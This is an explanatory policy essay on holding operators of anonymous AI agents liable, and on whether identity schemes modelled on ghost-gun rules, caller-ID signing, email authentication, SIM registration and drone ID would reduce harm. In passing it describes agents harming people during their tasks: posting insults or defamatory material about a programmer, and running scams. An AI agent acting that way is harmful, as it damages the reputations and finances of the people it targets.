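California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't exempt individuals, so it would apply to the hobbyist if the programmer sued him under California law. It doesn't impose strict liability, and he could still argue that he took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused her loss. The law also doesn't help a victim who can't find the operator.

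The FTC has taken a similar position on responsibility. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson thinks talking about agents as if they were people is an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson also said this was not the time for new laws. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

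Ferguson's remarks were about companies and are not a formal rule. The FTC's main statute covers individuals, but only for unfair or deceptive practices in or affecting commerce. It covers someone who uses agents at home to sell fake concert tickets. It might also cover the hobbyist if he sells his software, but it probably doesn't cover an operator who runs an agent as a social experiment.

The prominent disputes also tend to involve companies. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the safeguards on its models, after incidents including the Hugging Face break-in. That case may clarify what precautions a large developer owes the public, but a court could reasonably expect much less of someone running an agent on a laptop. Air Canada could not disappear when the customer complained, and it could easily pay what the tribunal ordered.

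### When the threat of a lawsuit deters carelessness

Economists often measure deterrence by the penalty a person can expect. For an operator whose agent causes harm, a simple version is

E = p × R

where *p* is the chance that someone identifies the operator and *R* is the sum the victim can actually recover. *R* is the court's award or what the operator is able to pay, whichever is smaller. The table uses invented figures for four operators whose agents each cause $100,000 of harm, assuming that every operator who is identified loses in court.

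| Operator | Chance of identification | Able to pay | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with a known address | 90% | $100,000 or more | $90,000 |
| A hobbyist using accounts in his own name | 50% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| The same hobbyist, well hidden | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| A well-hidden operator with almost no savings | 5% | $1,000 | $50 |

Suppose each of the four could prevent the harm by spending $500 a year on reviewing the agent's posts, and that without review there is a 1% chance of harm each year. Review would reduce expected penalties by $900 a year for the company, $200 for the hobbyist using his own name, $20 for the hidden hobbyist and 50 cents for the operator without savings. All four would be negligent not to review the posts, but only the company would save more than it spent.

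Raising the court's award from $100,000 to $1 million would multiply the company's expected penalty by ten if it could pay. It would not change the other operators' expected penalties, because they can't pay even $100,000. Identification helps more, but raising the chance of finding the nearly penniless operator from 5% to 50% only increases the expected penalty from $50 to $500, which is still tiny compared with the harm.

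The victim's costs weaken deterrence further. If identifying and suing the hidden hobbyist costs $30,000, the victim has little reason to sue for a 5% chance of recovering $40,000. If most victims give up, *p* is lower than the technical chance of tracing the operator. US bankruptcy law can also let a debtor escape a judgment for negligence, although generally not one for wilful and malicious injury.

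The formula leaves out other reasons to be careful. Many people would feel terrible about harming someone, and a hobbyist who works in software might fear losing his job. Prison can also deter people without savings, but prosecutors would need a crime to charge and, like plaintiffs, would have to find the operator.

### Proposed remedies

Compulsory insurance would compensate victims when operators can't pay. If the hobbyist had a policy, the programmer could recover her $100,000 from the insurer, which would also have a reason to demand precautions before covering him. But an operator who won't register an agent is unlikely to insure it. Some drivers don't insure their cars either, so in the UK the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers with money from a levy on insurers. A similar fund for agents could charge model vendors and hosting companies. Their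 customers would then pay for harm done by people who used neither type of company. The fund would also have to guard against claimants who had secretly run the agents themselves.

A law could punish concealment more heavily to make up for the low chance of catching hidden operators. If an operator causes harm *H* and has probability *p* of being identified, the penalty must be *H/p* for the expected penalty to equal the harm. With $100,000 of harm and a 5% chance of identification, that is $2 million, far more than most hobbyists could pay. A large penalty could still deter wealthy operators and companies. It could also frighten people who hide their names for good reasons, such as the disabled or ill users in Flanagan's examples, so a fair law would punish only concealment meant to avoid responsibility for harm.

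A court could also presume that an unidentified operator had directed the agent, unless the operator produced records showing otherwise. This would help in cases like MJ Rathbun's, where the operator deleted the agent's machine. US courts can already draw conclusions against someone who destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent. But a presumption is useful only once the victim has found the operator. It would be unfair to operators whose agents lacked a credential through no fault of their own. In a US defamation case, it might also conflict with the constitutional rule that the victim must prove fault.

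Duties on software distributors would give victims someone easier to find than the agent's operator, but the same software has many harmless uses. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for other people's potential misuse of it. The FTC cancelled the order the following year, when Ferguson was chair.

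The EU is extending liability for defective products to software, including AI, under a directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would not help much with hobbyists' agents, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include much of the software hobbyists use. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to a reputation alone, so the programmer in the example could not use it to claim compensation for her lost contract.

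## The comparison with untraceable home-built firearms

Home-built guns are a useful test case for rules on the models and software behind unidentified agents, because the United States has already tried to regulate gun parts that people can finish at home and use without giving a name. Since 2022, a federal rule has required companies to put serial numbers on many of the kits they sell for building guns at home and to run background checks on buyers.

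### How police trace a gun

American police can often learn who first bought a gun, even though the country has no national register of gun owners. Federal law requires licensed makers and importers to engrave or cast a serial number on each weapon, as Police and Security News' *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2023) explains. A trace then follows the gun's sales records:

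1. The police send the serial number and a description of the gun to the National Tracing Center. The center belongs to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates guns.
2. The center asks the maker or importer which wholesaler or dealer received the gun.
3. It follows the records to the shop that first sold the gun to the public.
4. The shop finds the form that the first buyer filled in, and gives the center the buyer's name.

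The center received 654,879 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. The crime analyst Asher (2026) calculates in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* that more than 80% of traces now identify a source, for the first time. The first buyer's name is only a lead, since that person may have sold the gun or had it stolen.

A gun finished from a kit or made with a 3D printer usually has no serial number, so the police have nothing to look up. People who make a gun for their own use generally don't need a federal licence. Before the 2022 rule, many companies also sold kits without a serial number or background check. These kits contained an unfinished frame, the part of a pistol that legally counts as the gun. A kit seller might have had the customer's name and card details, but a detective holding the finished gun couldn't tell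 which seller or sale it came from. Model vendors are in a similar position when they have an operator's account but can't connect it to an incident.

### The 2022 rule in court

The rule, which took effect on 24 August 2022, treats many kits and unfinished frames as firearms, so their manufacturers must be licensed, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. People can still make guns at home, but according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, licensed dealers who take in home-built guns must mark them and keep records.

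Opponents of the rule, including a kit producer and a retailer, argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not let ATF redefine a firearm to include hobbyists' kits (Roll Call, *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’*, 2025). The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch concluded for the majority that the Act covers at least some kits (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). The justices left room for later challenges over particular products (Howe, *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*).

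They did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). His order protects Defense Distributed, a maker of some of these products, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Josh C writes in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that the order covers only certain Defense Distributed products and leaves the rule in force for everyone else. Even NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls the win "narrow but important". The gun control group Everytown Law said it expected the Justice Department to appeal.

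### How many home-built guns police have found

ATF publishes counts of suspected home-built guns that police recovered and reported to it. The totals include conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. US law treats these devices as machine guns even when they aren't attached to a gun.

| Year | Total reported | Conversion devices | Total without conversion devices |
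|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | Not given | Not given |
| 2018 | 2,648 | Not given | Not given |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The 2023 total was the highest on record (The Trace, 2025), but less than 1% above the 2022 total. Excluding conversion devices, the count fell by 11%. This could be an early sign that the rule was working, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Another table in ATF's report lists only 6,296 machine guns, machine gun parts and conversion devices for 2022 and 2023, about 2,400 fewer than the sum of the yearly figures for conversion devices alone. If the whole difference belongs to 2023, the fall shrinks to about 1%.

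Conversion devices can also distort comparisons between states. North Dakota ranked ninth for home-built guns in 2022 and 2023, with 998, but it reported 980 conversion devices between 2019 and 2023, so most of the 998 were probably conversion devices rather than guns.

Changes in reporting account for some of the earlier rise. ATF has been teaching police to recognise home-built guns and report them even though nobody can trace them to a buyer, which can raise the count without any change in crime. ATF thinks both better reporting and a real increase contributed, and that police have many more such guns that they never reported. Home-built guns also rose from about 0.5% of all trace requests in 2017 to 5.3% in 2023, using ATF's totals, so the increase wasn't just due to police requesting more traces.

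A recovered gun was not necessarily used to hurt anyone. ATF linked guns and devices in its seven-year total of 92,702 to about 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent offences. Many of the rest may have come from cases of illegal possession or from people who found a gun.

### Whether the rule and other measures worked

The national figures end too early to show the rule's effect. Asher reports that, historically, more than 60% of the guns ATF managed to trace were over three years old when police recovered them. If home-built guns circulate for as long, most of those police recovered in 2023 came from kits sold before the rule took effect.

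More recent figures come from New York City. In *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, Kriegstein (2026) reports that police seized 10 home-built guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. From the start of the year to about 10 August, they seized 304 in 2024, 168 in 2025 and 199 in 2026. A police spokesperson credited the decline since 2024 to enforcement, lawsuits against makers and sellers, and laws from 2022 and 2025 restricting shipments into the city. Any of these could have helped, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The federal rule applied in all three years, so it can't easily explain why seizures were still high in 2024 and then fell.

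Cities elsewhere have also sued kit sellers. Los Angeles sued Polymer80, a large kit maker, which agreed in 2023 to pay $5 million and stop selling kits without serial numbers in California. Such a lawsuit is possible because the seller has a name, an address and money, even when its buyers are hard to find.

In contrast to the decline in New York, federal agents warned in September 2026 that home-built guns were becoming more common around Atlanta, according to 95.5 WSB's *Federal agents warn of growing number of ghost guns in metro Atlanta* (2026). Georgia has no comparable state law, which fits the view that New York's measures mattered, but the two cities differ in many other ways.

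The number of home-built guns can also fall without an equal fall in the number of armed people. Suppose a rule stops 100 people from buying kits. If 40 of them give up, 30 print guns and 30 buy stolen ones, the group has 70% fewer home-built guns but only 40% fewer guns in total. The printed guns are still untraceable, and tracing the stolen ones leads police to the people they were stolen from.

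Some people seem to have switched to printing guns. New York's police say they are still seeing more printed guns, and ATF reports that police across the country have encountered them more often in recent years. The city's totals don't separate printed guns from guns built from kits, and can't show how many people bought stolen guns instead.

Shootings are also a weak test. Gun violence in New York was more than 6% lower in August 2026 than a year earlier, while seizures of home-built guns were 18% higher. Home-built guns made up only about 6% of the guns police had seized that year, so the change in shootings probably had more to do with other guns.

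### Kits, files and copies

The rule on kits could work because customers were buying a physical part from a business. For an agent, the closest equivalent to that business is a model vendor or hosting company, which can check customers before serving them. An open-weight model is more like the digital design for a printed gun. Once it is public, people can copy it for free without going back to the developer.

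The US government has struggled to control gun designs. In 2015 Defense Distributed sued the State Department for requiring approval before it could publish its design files. The department settled in 2018 and let the company distribute them to Americans. *Is Code Protected Speech?* reports that government lawyers advised settling because the government would probably lose on free speech grounds. Developers of open-weight models might make a similar argument, although a court could decide that billions of model parameters are not speech.

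Free copying matters more for agents than for guns, because each printed gun takes material and time even if its design was free. An operator can start another agent in seconds, often on the same computer, so limiting the supply of parts does less to limit the number of agents than the number of guns.

As 3D-printed guns become more common, officials have sought controls on the printers. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney asked a Chinese printer maker to install software that would block the printing of common gun parts. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed requiring such software in every 3D printer sold in New York state. The equivalent for AI agents would be controls on graphics cards or home computers, whose owners mostly use them for other things. Some owners would also remove the controls, just as they can remove identification from open agent software.

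Neither rule would recall what people already have, so a kit gun from 2021 can still fire and a downloaded model can still run. Models go out of date much faster than guns, and an operator who wants the latest abilities has to keep getting new ones. A rule on future releases would therefore have more effect than a rule on future gun sales, but an old model that can write a defamatory post now will still be able to in ten years.

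### What happens after assembly

Unlike a finished gun, which works without anyone else's help, a finished agent depends on websites, accounts and often a bank, which can refuse it or limit what it does. Treating agents like guns would overstate the importance of the supply of parts.

Guns and agents also leave different evidence. A shooter usually has to be near the victim, where there may be cameras or witnesses, while an agent's operator can be in another country. A gun without a serial number can still leave distinctive marks on its cartridge cases. ATF's ballistics network uses images of these marks to connect shootings, and produced 193,269 leads in fiscal 2025. The marks can link two incidents without identifying anyone, as can a phone number that investigators plant with a scam agent. But cartridge cases can stay in an evidence room for years, while a hosting company may delete its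 logs after a few months.

Investigators also catch people who make guns for others. In Wisconsin, police found 3D printers, gun parts and a finished plastic pistol in the basement of a man who had been trading home-built guns for methamphetamine. A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Any customer of a gun maker might talk to the police, a risk that someone who runs an agent for their own use doesn't face.

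### Hobbyists and background checks

Most rules on parts also affect people who do nothing wrong. Under the 2022 rule, a hobbyist can still build a gun from a kit after passing a background check, but Judge O'Connor found that the rule restricted access to parts people need and contradicted a long tradition of personal gunsmithing. Hobbyists who build agents have no equivalent of the Second Amendment, but some would object to showing a passport before downloading software, especially if they wanted an agent to help with an illness or to criticise their government.

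An identity scheme for agents would also bring less benefit than background checks on gun buyers. A background check can stop a sale to someone the law bars from owning a gun, such as most people with a felony conviction. There is no comparable list of people barred from running an agent, so an identity check on operators would turn hardly anyone away, though it could help investigators later. Even if the kit rule turns out to have reduced shootings by keeping guns from prohibited buyers, an agent register couldn't be expected to bring the same benefit.

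Legislators would have trouble deciding which software to cover. ATF had to say how complete a kit must be before it counts as a gun, and O'Connor found its answer too vague. An agent can be a downloaded model, a few hundred lines of code and a list of website passwords, each of which also has ordinary uses. People could still download these pieces separately if a rule covered only complete agents, and extending the rule to every piece would make it apply to much of the software on the internet.

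A rule for model vendors or hosting companies would be easier to define because it could cover a paid service instead of software. The experience with firearm kits suggests introducing such a rule while operators still depend on those companies, then measuring the harm from all agents, including those that run on local models.

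## Whether identifying only the willing reduces harm

An identity scheme that misses some operators could still reduce harm, but it could also cause new harm. Phone companies, email providers and governments have run partial schemes for years, and their results are probably a better guide than predictions about agents.

### How a partial scheme could help or hurt

Careless operators have the most to gain from a quick warning. Suppose an agent insults people on a forum overnight, and its credential identifies an issuer that has the operator's email address. The forum complains in the morning, and the operator, who didn't know about the insults, switches the agent off by lunchtime.

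A scheme could also narrow the search for harmful agents. If most harmless agents carry credentials, a website with one employee to review suspicious activity can have that employee concentrate on agents without them. Operators who want to avoid attention then have to disguise their agents or borrow an account, and some may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

People may trust identified agents too much. If a shop removes its spending cap for agents with credentials, a thief who uses someone else's credential can steal more than before the scheme existed. Some harmless users will also lose access because they have no identity documents or want to keep an illness private. Honest operators bear the cost of complying, which gives an advantage to competitors who ignore the rules. For example, a price-comparison business that registers its agents and pays websites' fees may lose customers to one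 that does neither.

### How well identification sorts harmful agents from harmless ones

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 agents are harmful, and that 90% of the harmless agents identify themselves but only 5% of the harmful ones do.

| | Harmless agents | Harmful agents | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 8,910 | 5 | 0.06% |
| Unidentified | 990 | 95 | 8.8% |
| All | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |

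An unidentified agent is almost nine times as likely to be harmful as an agent picked at random. That would justify checking unidentified agents more closely, but 91% of them are still harmless, so a website that refused them all would turn away about ten harmless agents for every harmful one.

The result depends on how differently the two groups behave. If a share *g* of harmless agents and a share *b* of harmful ones identify themselves, a missing credential multiplies the odds that an agent is harmful by

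(1 − b) ÷ (1 − g)

In the example, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. A valid credential multiplies the odds by *b ÷ g*, or about one-eighteenth. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Harmful share of identified agents | Harmful share of unidentified agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 8.8% |
| Only 50% of harmless agents identify themselves | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 99% of harmless agents do | 0.05% | 49% |
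| 50% of harmful agents get credentials | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 90% of harmful agents get credentials | 1% | 1% |
| Only 0.1% of all agents are harmful | 0.006% | 0.9% |

Default-deny is therefore hardest to justify when a scheme is new. If only half of harmless agents have credentials, a website that refuses agents without them turns away 52 harmless agents for each harmful one. If 99% have credentials, it turns away about one harmless agent for each harmful one. If harmful operators get credentials as readily as everyone else, the scheme does not separate harmful agents from harmless ones.

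The example also assumes that the website can tell agents from people. If it can't, the 1,085 unidentified agents are mixed in with human visitors, who don't carry agent credentials either. With 100,000 human visitors, fewer than 0.1% of visitors without a credential are harmful agents, so a missing credential is almost useless as a warning.

### A rough estimate of the harm prevented

Sorting helps only if it changes what happens next. A simple estimate of the harm that a scheme prevents is

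(share of harm from careless operators × their compliance × effect of identification) + (share of harm from evaders × deterrence from higher costs)

Suppose careless operators cause 60% of the harm, 80% of them comply, and identification halves the harm done by those who comply. Evaders cause the other 40%, and higher costs deter a tenth of it. The scheme then prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, or 28% of the harm, and 24 of those 28 percentage points come from careless operators.

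| Assumption | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 28% |
| Careless operators cause only 20% of the harm | 16% |
| Only 30% of careless operators comply | 13% |
| Identification reduces their harm by only 20% | 14% |
| Higher costs deter no evaders | 24% |
| Evaders do 20% more harm because people trust their credentials | 16% |
| All the pessimistic figures, including the extra harm from evaders | −15% |

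In the last case the scheme makes things worse, because misplaced trust outweighs the small improvement among careless operators.

None of these inputs is known for agents. Investigators often can't name the operator, let alone say whether they were careless, so the split between the two groups is a guess. Compliance would be the easiest to measure, because OpenClaw's developers could add a registration prompt to the installer and count how many people accept. The effect of identification is harder to predict, since an operator who tells an agent to stop reporting comments might also ignore emails from an issuer. Deterrence depends on how much each evader expects to gain.

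The estimate also leaves out the burden on harmless people. A scheme that prevented 28% of the harm might not be worthwhile if it kept thousands of disabled people from using agents to shop.

### Signed caller ID and robocalls

Scammers often fake the number that appears on a victim's phone, so that a call from abroad seems to come from a local bank. To make this harder, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, told them to start using a system called STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works:

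1. The caller's phone company signs the call and gives it a rating. An A means that the company knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C usually means that it is passing on a call from elsewhere, such as another country.
2. The signature travels with the call through any companies in between.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the rating to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

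Phone companies have been slow to adopt call signing. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software, found that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company has recorded. The system works only on internet-based phone networks, and older equipment loses the signature, much as a relay can drop an agent's credential. According to TNS (2025), which sells call-screening services, the largest US carriers signed 84% of the calls between them in early 2025, compared with only 21% for a group that included smaller carriers.

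Robocalls, which use automatic dialling or recorded voices, have not fallen much. Americans received about 4.8 billion in February 2020, according to *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020). *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports 5.5 billion in October 2022, more than a year after the deadline. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) gives a total of 4.35 billion for July 2026, based on estimates from the call-blocking company YouMail. About half of these were telemarketing or suspected scams, and most of the rest were notifications and payment reminders.

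Robocalls totaled 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, the lowest 12-month figure since September 2022. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* says that complaints to the FCC fell significantly, although people may have given up complaining. Phone companies now block more calls, and regulators have acted against some of the companies that carry illegal ones, so any decline can't be attributed to signatures alone.

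Many illegal callers easily get a valid signature. The FCC's notice cites an estimate by Numeracle, a caller-identity company, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A rating. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of large banks, retailers and health care providers, and found that more than half had an A or B rating. Lingo Telecom, a phone company, gave A ratings to 3,978 calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

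The ratings do give some information about whether a call is a robocall. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C, compared with 3.2% of all calls. Calls with an A were thus half as likely as the average call to be robocalls. In the sorting example, agents with a credential were about eighteen times less likely to be harmful.

The main weakness of caller ID authentication is that each phone company vouches for its own customers. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* says a call's rating rests on the carrier's "word of mouth". Numeracle told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of calls, so they have a reason not to look too closely. An industry body, STI-GA, decides which companies may sign calls. The FCC reports that STI-GA has permanently withdrawn this right on its own initiative only from companies that didn't pay their fees or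 provide revenue data. Some companies that drew complaints about false ratings fixed the problem and kept the right or got it back. STI-GA (2026) defends its record and says it reacted "quickly and appropriately" to government action in 2025.

Removing a few carriers might stop many illegal calls. ZipDX, a company that commented to the FCC, traced 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers, while the FCC's database lists nearly 11,000 providers. In May 2026 the FCC proposed vetting companies more strictly before they can sign calls and permanently removing those that commit violations. Some callers would still get around the system. *Robocalls* (2026) notes that the system can't fully authenticate calls that come from abroad or pass through old equipment, and that robocallers have adapted to this.

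### Google and Yahoo's rules for bulk email

Email has a similar problem with forged senders. To prevent it, a bank can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its email (SPF) and add a digital signature to each message (DKIM). It can also publish a DMARC policy, which tells other email providers whether to deliver, send to spam or reject messages that claim to come from the bank but fail these checks.

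Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to set up all three. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says these senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing emails and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar requirements, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

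Many senders complied because Gmail could refuse their email. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counts 2.5 million domains that published new authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024, though Valimail sells email authentication and benefits if the rules succeed. Google reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to tech360.tv.

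However, compliance was often minimal. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which about half of the most popular million domains had a DMARC policy, but fewer than 20% had one instructing other providers to reject or quarantine forged email. A company can satisfy this part of Google's and Yahoo's rules, at least at first, with a policy that asks providers to take no action when someone forges its address.

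It is much less clear that the rules reduced fraud. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* says that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams early in the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but attributes the drop to new security features. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) describes several AI models that Google added that year, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the drop came from the sender rules.

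Phishing, in which scammers pose as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money, did not decline overall. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*. Attacks rose by another 10% in the second quarter of 2026, and June had the highest monthly total since April 2023, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*. These figures count fake websites, not emails that reach an inbox, so Gmail's users might be safer even though scammers are just as active. Phishing by text message, which the email rules don't address, rose by 40% in the second quarter of 2026.

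Phishers can pass email authentication without forging an address. DMARC shows that a message came from the domain in its address, but anyone can register a domain that sounds like a bank's and authenticate its emails correctly. The security company Darktrace found that 62% of the phishing emails it analysed passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). Darktrace's figure for 2025 was 70%. These figures may overstate the share of all phishing that passes, since other filters could have stopped many emails that fail DMARC before Darktrace saw them.

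Low take-up among legitimate senders made the checks less useful. In the January 2020 data used by *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024), only 10.4% of phishing emails passed DMARC, but fewer than half of legitimate emails passed either. By the sorting formula, failing the check multiplied the odds of phishing by less than 1.8. Both legitimate and phishing emails pass more often now. If 90% of legitimate emails and 70% of phishing emails pass, failing the check triples the odds of phishing, while passing it lowers them by only about a fifth.

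The rules may have done more to reduce nuisance email than fraud. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports Cloudflare data in which spam fell from 7.4% to 4.5% of scanned messages in a year, while malicious messages rose from 5.4% to 10.7%. This would fit a scheme that improved careless companies' behaviour but had little effect on criminals. But the figures are second-hand, and changes in what Cloudflare scans or how it classifies messages could explain part of the shift.

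### Compulsory SIM registration and crime

Many countries require people to show identification before using a prepaid SIM card. The police can then look up who registered a number used for extortion or a bomb threat. Unlike the email rules, this requirement applies to every customer, and a phone company can refuse to activate a card without the paperwork.

There is little sign that registering prepaid SIM cards reduces crime. The GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies, reported no evidence of a reduction in *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) and again in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016). Its members pay for the checks, so they have a reason to be sceptical. The lack of evidence also doesn't prove that registration fails, since few governments seem to have compared changes in crime with those in similar places without the rule. But by 2013 the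 UK, the Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand had all considered and rejected mandatory registration, reportedly in part because they saw no clear benefit to investigators.

Mexico introduced SIM card registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. Extortion rose by 40% in that period, according to *From anonymity to accountability*, a blog post by Cerillion, which sells billing software to phone companies. Registration probably didn't cause most of the rise, because organised crime in Mexico was already growing. In ABS-CBN's *SIM card registration could lead to rise in extortion, other crimes*, a campaigner says that someone leaked the register and sold it for about 500 pesos. If so, criminals could have used it to find victims.

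Criminals can also get SIM cards in other people's names. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* says that Pakistan's rules led to a black market in unregistered cards and more identity fraud. Privacy International campaigns against such registers, but the industry group GSMA warns in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* that registration may create an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards, and may exclude refugees and others who lack the required documents.

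### Remote identification of drones

Since September 2023 the US has required most drones weighing at least 250 grams to broadcast an identification number, their position and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to a registered owner. A hobbyist with an older or home-built drone can attach a small broadcasting module, or fly without one at certain approved sites.

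Remote identification for drones is close to what many people want for agents, since it makes owners traceable without publishing their names. It is unclear whether it has reduced dangerous flights. There seem to be no public figures on how many pilots comply or how often offenders broadcast a false number. A pilot who wants to stay anonymous can leave the module off, but a drone hovering over an airport without a signal is still visible, and the police can search the surrounding area for the pilot. An agent without a credential may look like any other visitor to a website, and its operator could be anywhere.

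### Which of these schemes agents resemble

None of the schemes has clearly reduced crime. The email rules achieved the most, because they quickly changed how millions of ordinary senders behaved. Only some of the reasons for this would apply to agents.

| | Bulk email | Phone calls | Prepaid SIM cards | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens without identification | Gmail can reject the message | The call often goes through | The card doesn't work | The agent can often pass as a person |
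| Who vouches for the user | The owner of the domain | A phone company that earns money from the calls | The shop or phone company that sells the card | A model vendor, a registrar or nobody |
| How abusers get valid identification | They register a new domain | They find a lax phone company | They use a card in someone else's name | They borrow or buy an account |

Google could enforce its rules because senders can't avoid the check by disguising an email as something else. It also combined identification with a 0.3% limit on spam complaints, so a company that authenticates its messages but exceeds the limit still has trouble reaching inboxes. STIR/SHAKEN has no equivalent limit built into its ratings, and a SIM register contains only a name.

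Agents that companies run for the public most resemble bulk email. Meta and OpenAI want their agents to work on large websites, and a few firms such as Cloudflare and Visa can set terms for much of the web. If enough websites required credentials, the companies that run these agents might adopt them within a year or two, as bulk senders did. A guaranteed tier of access, as in the AI AGENT Act, would give them more reason to do so.

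Self-hosted agents are more like calls from small phone companies with old equipment, because many of their operators have no easy way to provide a credential. Criminal operators, like phishers, may gain far more than a credential costs them. A new domain usually costs a few dollars, while the average wire transfer scammers requested from businesses in the second quarter of 2026 was $61,732, according to APWG.

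Experience with email and phone calls suggests ways to improve an identity scheme for agents. An issuer that keeps vouching for abusive operators should lose its own standing, and someone who doesn't earn money from those operators should decide when that happens. Websites should also limit what identified agents can do, and reduce an agent's access when people complain about it.

A threshold like Google's could protect people who run a single agent for private reasons. For example, a website might require credentials only from operators whose agents make more than 5,000 requests a day. Google adds up messages from all of a company's subdomains, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its messages among them. A website would find it harder to add up requests from agents that appear unrelated.

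A large website could also test whether credentials reduce harm before requiring them from everyone. It could require them for new agent accounts in half of its forums, chosen at random, and compare confirmed abuse between the two halves over six months. It would also need to count abuse by accounts that claim to be human, and check whether agents refused in one half moved to the other.
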